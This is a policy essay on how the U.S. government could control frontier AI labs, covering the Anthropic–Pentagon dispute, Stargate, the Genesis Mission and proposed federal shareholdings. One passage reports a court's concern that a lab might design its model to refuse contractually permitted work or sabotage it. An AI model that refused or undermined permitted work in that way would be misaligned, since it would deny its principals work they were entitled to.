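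Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports Anthropic's argument that the September ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. That ruling stands for now. The full court had not decided on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing looked likely. The government was expected to appeal Judge Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

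No court has decided whether Hegseth could have used the DPA. An order would probably have been easy to carry out, at least at first. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude Gov, the version for national security users, and had no technical way to enforce the limits. The Pentagon could have ignored them without help from Anthropic's engineers, so a compelled contract would only have had to remove two clauses.

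The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the contract allowed, as quoted in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Judge Lin, however, found no articulable reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage its model. But even an honest lab could obey a DPA order while training its next model to be more cautious about weapons. Officials who wanted lasting authority over use would therefore also need some authority over training, which nobody in this dispute asked for.

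The Pentagon was less ready to do without Claude than Hegseth suggested at the February meeting, when he told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" that had never raised such concerns. It kept negotiating after announcing the ban, telling Anthropic "we are very close here", and by August the government was discussing work with Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

### The case for public ownership, and the staff

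In October 2026, the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman argued in the news outlet Zeteo for nationalizing AI. The usual democratic case for public ownership is that a few executives make decisions that could affect everyone, and voters cannot remove them. Regulation leaves those executives in charge of the technology and gives them a reason to lobby for weaker rules. Public ownership would at least make an elected government responsible for the result.

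The Anthropic dispute complicates this argument, because the company wanted limits on surveillance of Americans and the elected government wanted them removed. A nationalized Anthropic could not have refused to remove them. Public ownership would protect the public from a reckless company executive, but protection from a reckless administration would require separate legal limits and courts willing to enforce them.

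A more practical objection is that the researchers might leave. Neither the DPA nor nationalization can make them stay, because the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labor. California also refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements. Compensation could make the problem worse, since it would turn employees' shares into cash and remove one of their main reasons to stay. Participants in the IAPS workshop expected the government to prefer less coercive methods, partly to draw on private talent. This helps explain their low forecasts for compulsion (3 percent) and nationalization (4 percent).

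The evidence for a mass departure is mixed. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Only about a dozen reportedly resigned, but Google decided not to renew the contract. In 2023, most of OpenAI's staff made a more serious threat to leave, though Microsoft had offered them jobs and they wanted their chief executive back. Both cases suggest employees can change a company's decision without many of them leaving. But neither group faced a government takeover, and a government might be harder to persuade than a board.

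If the government nationalized a lab, the few dozen people who knew how to run its largest training jobs might leave, and losing them might stop a training run altogether. To keep them, the government could offer large bonuses or take over every leading lab so that they had no American competitor to join. Departures would matter less if AI models came to do most of the research, which is also when the reasons for nationalizing would be stronger.

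### The delay case under compulsion

Suppose the president wants the next training run to start at once, fearing that China has stolen the weights, but the lab wants three months to study ambiguous safety results. The Pentagon sends the lab a Defense Production Act order to deliver the new model by a set date.

Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company that cannot meet a delivery date must refuse it and offer the earliest date it can meet. The lab could therefore say that it needs three more months to make a model that works safely. Officials who suspected stalling would need their own experts to prove it, and most of the experts work for the labs. A court fight could easily last longer than the delay.

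If the lab wants to start a training run and officials want to wait, an order to supply a model would not help them, but an allocation order might, since it could forbid the lab to use its data center for the run. Officials could also occupy the lab's chips with an urgent order for computing time, which the lab would have to put ahead of its own projects. That would be a clumsy way to pause a run, and it might fail if a judge concluded that the government did not really need the computing time. Judge Lin looked closely at the government's motives in the Anthropic case.

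The table assumes that courts allow each measure. Some entries are inferences.

| | Compelled contract | Allocation of compute | Nationalized lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts? | Company, by a date in the order | Company, if it has enough chips | Government |
| Who stops? | Company | Government or company | Government |
| Who holds the weights? | Company, and government if the order covers them | Company | Government |
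| Who decides use? | Government for what it ordered; company for the rest | Company, within the limits on its compute | Government |
| Who can dismiss the leadership? | Company's board | Company's board | Government |

At a nationalized lab, the president could order a training run to start and replace any manager who refused. Researchers who thought the run reckless could still resign, and if enough did, it might start later than the lab had proposed.

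## Who controls the computers: Stargate and the Genesis Mission

A government that nationalized OpenAI would get its model weights but few computers. OpenAI spent only $46 million on capital equipment in the first quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026), and had about $665 billion of purchase commitments, mostly long-term deals to rent data centers and chips. The companies that rent machines to OpenAI therefore have some power over its training runs. Officials might hope to use that power or to own the machines themselves.

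Private companies own Stargate's computers, and the president endorsed the venture. The Genesis Mission is a federal program at government laboratories, but it relies on private companies for chips and for the most capable models.

### What the owner of a data center can decide

The owner of a data center can switch off the machines, decline to renew a lab's contract or refuse to build more. Even without legal authority over AI, the owner could stop a training run in minutes, and the lab might need months or years to find as many chips elsewhere.

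How much this matters depends on the lab's alternatives. Suppose a lab rents 40 percent of its compute from one company and 20 percent from each of three others, and its next run needs 30 percent of its compute at a single site. Only the largest supplier could stop the run by refusing service. If the lab could split the run between two sites, the largest supplier could no longer stop it either.

Contracts also restrict owners. A company that has promised capacity for many years cannot lawfully withdraw it because it dislikes the tenant's safety results, unless the contract allows this. The company may also need the tenant's payments. Oracle, which supplies much of OpenAI's compute, raised $20 billion in November 2026 to complete the funding for its OpenAI contract (Faisal 2026, *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded*). If Oracle cut OpenAI off, it would lose the customer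 for whom it had raised the money.

Refusing service is also the only decision that comes with owning the computers. The owner does not choose the training data and cannot begin a training run without the lab's weights and researchers. It has even less say over the model's release. Training may take hundreds of thousands of chips, but a lab can run one copy of the finished model on perhaps a few dozen. An owner could make it hard for a lab to serve millions of customers or run thousands of copies for AI research, but could not stop a small group from using the model.

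### Stargate at the White House

President Trump announced Stargate at the White House on his first full day in office, alongside Sam Altman, Oracle's founder Larry Ellison and Masayoshi Son, chief executive of the Japanese investment company SoftBank (Fortune, 2025). SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a joint statement with OpenAI, described Stargate as a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure "for OpenAI" and would begin deploying $100 billion immediately.

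The partners divided the work as follows:

- SoftBank had financial responsibility, and Son would be chairman.
- OpenAI had operational responsibility.
- Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, joined the two lead partners in providing the initial equity.
- Arm, Microsoft and Nvidia were technology partners, together with Oracle and OpenAI.

The partners did not define "operational responsibility", but they gave only OpenAI a role in deciding what the machines would train. SoftBank could presumably slow construction by withholding money.

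The Stargate partners said they looked forward to developing AGI and called the venture critical to that effort. At the White House, Son went further, saying AGI was coming "very, very soon" and was not the goal, because artificial superintelligence would follow (Fortune (2025)).

Stargate's funding was less certain. Data Phoenix cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and SoftBank planned to contribute over $15 billion each, together a little over 6 percent of the $500 billion, and raise the rest from other investors and lenders. Elon Musk, then a government adviser, said publicly that the venture did not have the money.

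### From a company to a brand

The joint company seems never to have operated. By February 2026 it had hired no staff and was not developing any data centers, according to three people involved who spoke to The Information (summarized in The Decoder, *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*). The three main partners had argued over who was responsible for what. OpenAI then tried to build its own data centers, but lenders would not finance a company with such heavy losses.

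OpenAI went back to its partners and made a separate deal with each. Its deal with Oracle covered 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, and the two companies would share any cost overruns and savings. For a site in Milam County, Texas, OpenAI would sign the lease and control the design, while SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy would develop and own the project.

The Stargate name survived, and by April 2026 it had become a "catchall brand" for all of OpenAI's data center plans, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). So there is no longer a Stargate board or chairman whom a president could usefully call. Officials who wanted to influence the computers would have to deal with OpenAI or with each site's owners.

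The next table lists the seven American sites in Epoch AI's April 2026 survey, *OpenAI Stargate*. Capacity includes cooling and other overheads, and the information on who owns the chips comes from 2025 company announcements.

| Site | Planned capacity (gigawatts) | Developer | Chip owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Crusoe | Oracle |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Vantage | Oracle |
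| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | SB Energy | SoftBank |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Vantage | Oracle |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Related Digital | Oracle |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank |

OpenAI would use all seven sites but wouldn't own the chips at any of them. Oracle would own the chips at sites with more than 80% of the planned capacity, so it would be the company best placed to interrupt OpenAI's work.

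Only Abilene was running in April. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates, partly from satellite images, that all eight of its buildings were probably in operation by November 1. The site has cost about $31 billion and has the computing power of about a million Nvidia H100 chips, or 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. CalcSnippets' *OpenAI’s 10GW Compute Push Is the Kind of Infrastructure Story* reports that OpenAI has said it trained GPT-5.5 there on Oracle's cloud. An Oracle employee with access to the right switches could presumably have stopped that training run.

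OpenAI also announced in April that it had passed its target of 10 gigawatts of computing capacity in the United States, nearly three years early. That total counts signed contracts, most of them for data centers that did not yet exist. Two of the gigawatts come from Amazon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. Plans can also change, as they did when OpenAI dropped an expansion at Abilene and Microsoft took the adjacent site.

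Each new supplier gives OpenAI an alternative if another refuses service. Oracle's leverage over OpenAI may therefore weaken over time, though a training run that needs the largest available cluster would still depend on that cluster's owner.

### The Ohio campus

The largest deal came in August 2026, when OpenAI agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts of capacity for 20 years at a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus, and OpenAI (2026) says it will use the capacity for frontier training and for its products. The first 800 megawatts should be ready in 2028 and the rest by 2032. OpenAI's announcement does not use the Stargate name, but the campus involves Stargate's two lead partners and would be almost as large as the seven earlier sites combined.

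Nvidia, which will be the only supplier of AI chips to the campus, has also guaranteed part of the lease. If OpenAI became insolvent or stopped paying, Nvidia would cover much of the owners' loss, up to $105 billion for the first 4.25 gigawatts. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* explains that Nvidia could instead take over a lease or help find another tenant. Nvidia could therefore gain control of one of the world's largest training sites because OpenAI ran out of money, without any public decision about who should control it. The lease would not include OpenAI's weights, however, so Nvidia would need another lab as a tenant or a model of its own.

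### What the government gave

The federal government has helped these ventures in three main ways:

- **Political backing.** The president presented Stargate as a national achievement, although the partners had been working on it since 2024.
- **Land.** Part of the Ohio campus is on land that the Energy Department controls. The plant was one of 16 federal sites to which the department could invite technology companies, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*.
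- **Permits.** The Ohio campus has a place in FAST-41, a federal program that coordinates environmental reviews and publishes deadlines for them. The program does not waive any environmental law, and in July Ohio's environmental agency found one of the project's water filings incomplete.

Stargate received no federal money at its launch, and Nvidia guaranteed the lease for the Ohio campus. The federal government did not take a stake in Stargate, though it has taken stakes in some other technology firms.

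None of the partners' announcements gives officials a right to approve training runs, inspect models or obtain the weights. The Energy Department could have asked for such rights in Ohio, since a landlord can attach conditions to the use of its land. It may have negotiated some security terms in private, but it had a reason not to ask for much because it wanted to attract companies to 16 sites.

Stargate therefore fails both parts of the IAPS test, because the government neither has authority over training nor acquires the model. It is national mainly because its sites are in the United States and the president has welcomed them.

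### The Genesis Mission's platform

The Genesis Mission has a much clearer chain of command. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump's order of November 24, requires the energy secretary to "establish and operate" a computing platform for science. The president's science adviser provides general leadership and coordinates other agencies. Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, leads the mission.

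The platform is supposed to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud services, federal scientific data, AI models for particular sciences, and robotic laboratories. A chemist looking for a better battery material, for example, might ask an AI agent to suggest candidates, simulate them on a supercomputer, and send the best ones to a robotic laboratory. The results would go back into the model to improve its next suggestions. The order asked for a first demonstration within 270 days, by August 21, 2026, if funding was available.

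Trump's comparison with the Manhattan Project has some institutional basis, because that project gave rise to the Energy Department's laboratories. But *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) describes a $5 billion effort to which several agencies contribute. That is a small fraction of what a project on the Manhattan Project's scale would cost today.

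The department has spread the money widely. It announced $320 million in December 2025, largely for work at national laboratories (Zhang's *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025)). In October 2026 it awarded another $159 million to 12 larger projects, bringing the first year's total to 297. The 12 include a simulation of a fusion device, tools for designing enzymes, and a system for managing underground heat (Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026)).

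The executive order behind the Genesis Mission cannot appropriate money, and the next president could revoke it, as Trump revoked Biden's order on frontier models. OpenAI's lease in Ohio could easily outlast the mission. Gil has said that for the mission to last, Congress must appropriate more for research and pass a bipartisan law establishing it (Axios, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). He has also denied reports that the department is diverting other research funds to Genesis (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026).

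### Whose machines and whose models?

The department is adding computers through the Genesis Consortium, which has 27 industrial partners. Nvidia and Oracle are installing about 10,000 AI chips at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, and AMD and HPE are building a system of similar size at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, according to Power Magazine. Both systems were due to start operating in 2026. A cluster of 100,000 chips should follow at Argonne in 2027.

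These machines are large for science but not for a frontier lab. Each of the eight buildings at Abilene holds about 50,000 chips, so the 2027 cluster would match two buildings and the 10,000-chip system would fill a fifth of one.

The term "public machines" is also a slight simplification. When the department announced its Oak Ridge partnership with AMD in October 2025, an official said the companies would provide the capital and the machines, the department would host the machines, and both sides would share the computing power. Under such an arrangement, the government controls the site and the electricity, so it could switch the system off, but it may have promised its partners a share of the running time.

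The department pays scientists to train specialized models, and the frontier labs supply general ones. OpenAI agreed in January 2025, before Genesis existed, to run one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. In December 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among 24 organizations that signed agreements to collaborate on Genesis.

If a model runs on the government's own supercomputer, the government has a copy of the weights, though the lab's license still limits what it may do with them. Trump's order requires the energy secretary to write policies on the ownership and licensing of whatever the mission produces, along with standard agreements for sharing models. If a company and a national laboratory train a model together, who owns it will depend on those documents.

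### Does Genesis aim at AGI?

Trump's order does not mention AGI. Its purpose is to speed up scientific discovery, and the department's stated goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade (Department of Energy (2025)). A program could do that with many narrow models, without ever building a general-purpose system.

The department's recent language could mislead readers about this. It now describes its projects as "Super Intelligence (SI)", the term the White House used for its September 2026 accord, but the underlying work has not obviously changed. The department seems to use the term for roughly what most people call AI. For example, its description of one of the October projects calls it an "SI platform", though the project's title includes "Multi-agent AI Expert".

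The boundary may become less clear. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) reports that Gil counts creating frontier models tailored to science as one measure of the mission's success. The order also calls for AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. Agents that could do this well in chemistry might also help automate AI research, which is how many people expect AGI to arrive. For now, the program has neither the mandate nor enough chips to compete with the frontier labs.

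Genesis would pass the IAPS test for a model that the department trained and owned, because officials would decide when to train it and how to use it. But nobody expects an enzyme model to be AGI. When Genesis uses a lab's general model, the department gets at most a copy, and the lab has already made the training decisions.

### Adding an industrial consortium

In *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, Benson Pham argues that Genesis is an incomplete AGI effort because it supplies a scientific platform but has no mechanism for coordinating power, construction and finance across many firms. Pham proposes a National AGI Consortium that would do this work alongside Genesis and give companies shared access to compute through the national laboratories. The private labs would do the training.

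The federal government would release money as the consortium met agreed milestones, and companies would match it. Independent auditors would check the spending, the Defense Department would oversee the consortium, and Congress would have to renew it every five years. Pham borrows the idea of an expiry date from SEMATECH, the semiconductor consortium, whose board voted in 1994 to stop taking federal money after fiscal year 1996.

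The diagnosis is now partly out of date. The Energy Department has its 27 industrial partners, and in Ohio it worked with a developer, a utility, a chipmaker and a lab without any federal consortium. But the Ohio deal does not include Pham's rule that no single firm should monopolize federally supported resources, and one lab will have use of all 8 gigawatts, partly on federal land.

Pham's design could create a source of control that Pham does not discuss. If labs came to depend on the shared compute, whoever allocated it could refuse time for a training run that looked unsafe. But the companies would have a majority on the board, so they would be voting on one another's runs. A lab's competitors would have a commercial reason to find its safety results worrying, and the arrangement would also raise antitrust concerns. Congress could threaten not to renew the consortium, but it would vote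 only every five years, which is too seldom to help much in a dispute over three months.

### The delay case

The table gives answers for Stargate and for the two kinds of model that Genesis uses. Some entries are inferences.

| | Stargate | Genesis: the department's own model | Genesis: a lab's model on a federal machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts? | OpenAI | Department | Lab, on its own or rented machines |
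| Who stops? | OpenAI; chip or building owner, perhaps in breach of contract | Department | Lab |
| Who holds the weights? | OpenAI, on rented machines | Department, unless an agreement says otherwise | Lab, with a copy at the federal site |
| Who decides use? | OpenAI | Department, within its agreements with partners | Lab sets the license; department can decline to use the model |
| Who can dismiss the leadership? | OpenAI's board | President | Lab's board |

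If officials wanted OpenAI to postpone a training run at Abilene and OpenAI wanted to go ahead, the officials could ask Oracle to cut off the machines. Oracle would probably want legal protection first, perhaps from a DPA allocation order, and OpenAI might move some of the work to Amazon or Microsoft in the meantime. Officials could also delay permits in Ohio, but that would only affect training runs in 2028 or later.

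If OpenAI waited, it would still have to pay for its chips. Abilene cost about $31 billion, and if its equipment lasts five years, three months of use is worth roughly $1.6 billion. OpenAI could recover some of this value by letting customers or safety researchers use the chips. But a lab with $665 billion of commitments may find it harder to pause than one with smaller commitments, whoever has the formal authority.

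Under Genesis, the department could postpone any run on its own machines by refusing to schedule it, but this would not delay a frontier run at Abilene. A president who wanted to speed up development would also have trouble, because the federal clusters are too small and the license for a lab's model might not allow further training.

### The deployment case

Stargate would not help the military use OpenAI's model in a way OpenAI had refused, because Oracle has no right to offer the model to anyone else, even though the weights are on its chips. Officials who opposed a public release could press Oracle and the computers' other owners not to serve the model. Oracle might agree, since it sells a good deal to the federal government. But OpenAI would need only one willing supplier for a limited release, and it would need hardly any compute to publish the weights.

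The government has more practical power when the model is already on a government supercomputer. If the model ran on a classified network, the lab probably could not see how officials used it, just as Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude Gov. Officials could go beyond the license without the lab's help, at least until somebody found out. The lab could then sue or withhold its next model, and the government's copy would be out of date within months.

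Owning the computers helps the government exclude a model more than it helps it obtain one. When Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, the order covered the Energy Department and therefore its work on Genesis. The department could comply without access to Anthropic's weights. But if the only AGI belonged to a lab that refused the government's terms, the department would have no AGI to run, even if it set aside every chip at Argonne.

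## Government shareholdings in AI companies

Owning part of a lab might seem a more promising way for officials to get a model than owning computers, which won't get them one if the lab refuses their terms. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and President Trump each suggested that the public should hold shares in the leading AI companies. Sanders mainly wanted shareholder votes, while Trump talked mostly about money.

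### The proposals of 2026

On June 5, Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He said this would make the American public partners in "this revolution", but did not say how large the stakes would be or whether they would carry votes. He was no more specific in an interview that TIME published on October 1, in which he ruled out nationalizing the labs and, when asked about taking shares in them, replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

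Sanders released a bill on June 18. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a one-time tax that companies pay in new shares, after which the government would own half of every class of stock. Its other main terms are:

- It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI, including data center owners, chipmakers and robotics firms.
- A company with other businesses, such as Google, would have to separate its AI business within 90 days.
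- A commission of seven would vote the shares and name as many directors as they allow. The president would choose the members from lists that congressional leaders submit, and the Senate would confirm them.
- Those directors would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the other shareholders' expense.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that a 5 percent annual payout would give every American more than $1,000. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the money is supposed to come from dividends, though Sanders conceded that many AI firms do not yet make a profit.

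OpenAI's idea is much milder than Sanders's. In July, the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman was floating a plan for each leading AI company to give 5 percent of its equity to US sovereign funds (Moon, 2026). OpenAI had already proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth. Sanders told NPR that Altman "was not enthusiastic" about the Sanders version, and that the other major chief executives weren't either (*Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*).

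Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in the company. Dario Amodei has suggested other ways to share the gains from AI, including taxes on AI companies and investment accounts for every citizen.

Congress had enacted none of this by early December 2026, and the government had announced no stake in OpenAI or Anthropic. The Sanders bill will expire with the current Congress in January unless someone reintroduces it.

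### Intel and US Steel

An ordinary share entitles its owner to part of any dividend and usually to one vote. Shareholders vote on directors, mergers and changes to the company's charter, but not on individual products. A large shareholder can often negotiate a seat on the board. A "golden share", usually a single share, lets its holder veto certain decisions however little of the company it represents.

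*The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) reports that the federal government now owns stakes in 40 companies. Its holdings in Intel and US Steel carry very different rights.

In August 2025, the government acquired 433 million shares in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, much of which it already owed the company in grants. The 9.9 percent stake made the government Intel's largest shareholder but gives it almost no formal say. The government took no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It can buy another 5 percent only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories. The government has made a great deal of money from the shares, about $60 billion according to Trump.

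Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, needed federal approval to buy US Steel in June 2025, so it offered the government a golden share in US Steel. The share pays nothing, but US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, send jobs or production abroad, cut its promised investments or close certain plants early. The president can also appoint one director.

That September, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The commerce secretary reportedly told the company that the president would use the golden share to prevent this, and US Steel dropped the plan. The power to veto a shutdown can therefore let the government make a company keep operating, which could matter a lot for a lab that wanted to withdraw a model from the military.

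### A 5 percent stake in Anthropic

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). A 5 percent stake would be worth about $75 billion. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for the sale, describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
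| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |

If the government received its 5 percent in Class A shares and all the company's ordinary shares were Class A, it would have 5 percent of 49.9 percent, or about 2.5 percent of the general vote. Its actual share would be a little higher because Class N shares do not vote. If Class N shares made up a quarter of the company, the government would have 3.3 percent of the vote.

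The founders could outvote the government even if every other Class A shareholder supported it. They could likewise outvote the investors who bought 1.127 billion shares in the offering, which Anthropic (2026) completed on November 20. Those investors own about 6 percent of the company and, according to the filing, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes two situations in which Class A votes would count for more. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to cast their votes, those votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders' votes also disappear once their holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Even then, the trust would still choose most of the directors. Mowshowitz (2026),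 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust will run the company once enough founders leave, but that until then the founders and employees together can overrule it.

Shareholders are a further step removed from training decisions, because the board appoints and supervises the chief executive, who runs the company and decides whether to start a training run. The government would have a small part in electing a minority of the board.

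Class N shares would give the government no vote at all. Anthropic has already given its own Public Benefit Fund about 5 percent of the company in Class N shares, so it could presumably make a similar gift to a federal fund without giving up any votes.

### The same stake in OpenAI

A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth about $43 billion at the company's early 2026 valuation of about $850 billion. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time, so a federal shareholder might vote on matters such as a merger but would not elect directors.

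The foundation's safety and security committee can halt a model's release, which no ordinary shareholder can do. On safety and security questions, the directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments like these when they reviewed the restructuring, although neither state received shares. Their legal powers gave them more influence over deployment than a $43 billion holding would give the federal government.

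### What half of every class would give

Sanders's bill would also give the government half of the special classes. At Anthropic, the government would receive a second founders' share and a second trust share. If the two founders' shares evenly split that class's 50.1 percent of the general vote, the commission would have 25.05 percent from that class and 24.95 percent from Class A, for a total of 50 percent.

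With the support of a few other shareholders, the commission could win most general votes. But it and the trust would hold one Class T share each, so neither could outvote the other when electing the majority of the board. Under Delaware law, directors normally stay until shareholders elect successors, so a deadlock would probably leave the existing directors in charge. Sanders says the bill would let the public prevent harmful AI developments, but at Anthropic the commission might need the trust's agreement to do so.

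The bill also forbids the commission to use its votes in ways that coordinate competing companies. In the delay case, it could push one lab to postpone a run for three months, but a competitor or shareholder could sue if it pushed every lab to do the same. The American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, points out that this ban would be hard to enforce, because government directors at every AI company would share the same goals and probably vote alike. Supporters of a joint pause might welcome weak enforcement, but it would be odd to make a pause depend on a loophole.

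The commission's independence is also doubtful. The bill lets the president remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the *Slaughter* ruling, issued eleven days after Sanders released the text, may invalidate that protection. If it does, a president could decide how the commission votes its half of every AI company's shares.

### Terms that would give the government real authority

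The size of a holding matters much less than the rights attached to it. A golden share in a lab could require the government's consent before the lab:

- starts a training run, or a program of automated AI research, above a set size
- begins to use a new model internally
- releases a model or transfers its weights
- withdraws a model from government use or adds restrictions to it

The last of these would work like the veto over closing a steel plant. The others would let officials block actions but not initiate them. To meet both IAPS conditions, the government would also need a copy of the weights and the right to use that copy as it saw fit. It would need advance notice of training runs too, since it cannot veto one it doesn't know about.

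It is less clear why an American lab would agree, since it needs no permission to train a model, while Nippon Steel needed permission to buy an American company. Officials would have to offer something in return, such as federal land, a large contract or the antitrust exemption the labs have asked for. At Anthropic, the founders could probably block the necessary change to the charter unless Congress passed a law to override them.

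### Owner and regulator at once

Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that owning AI companies would give the government an incentive to keep them from failing. The bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but officials could still help a company by approving a risky model or going easy on its safety violations.

If Sanders's fund were worth $7 trillion and paid out 5 percent a year, each American would get a little over $1,000 annually. If regulators then blocked a major release and AI shares fell by 20 percent, the payment would drop to a little over $800, and both voters and the president who had appointed the regulators would notice.

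A reasonable reply is that the government already has a financial interest in these companies because it takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax, a much larger claim than a 5 percent shareholding. It can also put informal pressure on companies without owning shares in them. Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign about two weeks before the government bought its stake, and the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic although it owned no shares in the company.

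This seems a good answer for a small stake but a poor one if the government owns half the industry. Even a small stake, unlike tax receipts, gives a president a daily figure to boast about, as Trump does with Intel's share price. Holding non-voting shares in a fund separate from the safety regulator would reduce the conflict but also remove the influence Sanders wants.

### Bostrom's Open Global Investment model

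The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the most developed case for governing AGI through ownership. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that one or more companies build AGI, that people and governments all over the world buy shares in these companies, and that the host government regulate the companies. In a preamble to a later version, he calls the model "basically the status quo" and says he does not hold it with great conviction.

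In Bostrom's main example, a single listed American company leads the field. Its shares might carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, and only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy the shares with more votes. Even rival governments could invest, perhaps up to 20 percent per country. The United States could block unsafe products and halt the development of more advanced models until the company met its standards. In return, it would promise not to nationalize the company or impose confiscatory taxes. Bostrom would presumably consider a 50 percent tax paid in shares confiscatory.

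The argument relies on property rights, which are older and better tested than any institution someone might design for AGI. If powerful people in many countries owned shares, they would have a personal reason to defend those rights. China might also race less hard if it could buy part of the winner.

Bostrom also argues that the model is fairer to the rest of the world than an American government project, which would exclude about 96 percent of humanity. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person has everything). Global share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while a project that Americans owned equally, with nothing for anyone else, would score about 0.96. The gap is small, and the comparison captures ownership better than control. Since Anthropic's listing, for example, investors around the world can buy its shares but cannot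 outvote seven founders.

A more serious difficulty is that the government must keep the power to halt development while convincing investors that it will not take their property. A long ban on the company's best model could destroy much of its value, and shareholders might see little difference between that and expropriation. A promise not to expropriate would also be least reliable when investors most needed it, since a later Congress could repeal the law behind it. Bostrom suggests putting data centers in several countries, which could seize them if the United States broke its promise. That might deter the US government, but it would also give each of those countries some physical control over the company.

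### The deployment case at a partly state-owned lab

The table assumes the golden share carries all the terms suggested above but no right to a copy of the weights. Several entries are inferences.

| | 5% holding | Golden share | Sanders's bill | Bostrom's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts? | Company | Company, with government consent | Company, under a partly federal board | Company |
| Who stops? | Company | Company or government | Company's board | Company or host government |
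| Who holds the weights? | Company | Company | Company | Company |
| Who decides use? | Company | Company; government can veto releases and new restrictions | Company's board | Company, within the host's rules |
| Who can dismiss the leadership? | Company's board | Company's board | Company's board | Company's board |

Suppose the Pentagon wants to use a lab's new model for surveillance and the lab refuses. With a 5 percent stake, the government could propose a shareholder resolution, but such resolutions are usually advisory. A golden share would help if the lab had already supplied the model without restrictions and now wanted to add some, but not if the lab had never agreed to that use.

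Under Sanders's bill, the commission might side with the lab against the Pentagon. It would have to promote public safety and workers' welfare, and its members would include a privacy expert as well as someone representing national security. The president would probably try to settle such a dispute within the government by replacing commissioners.

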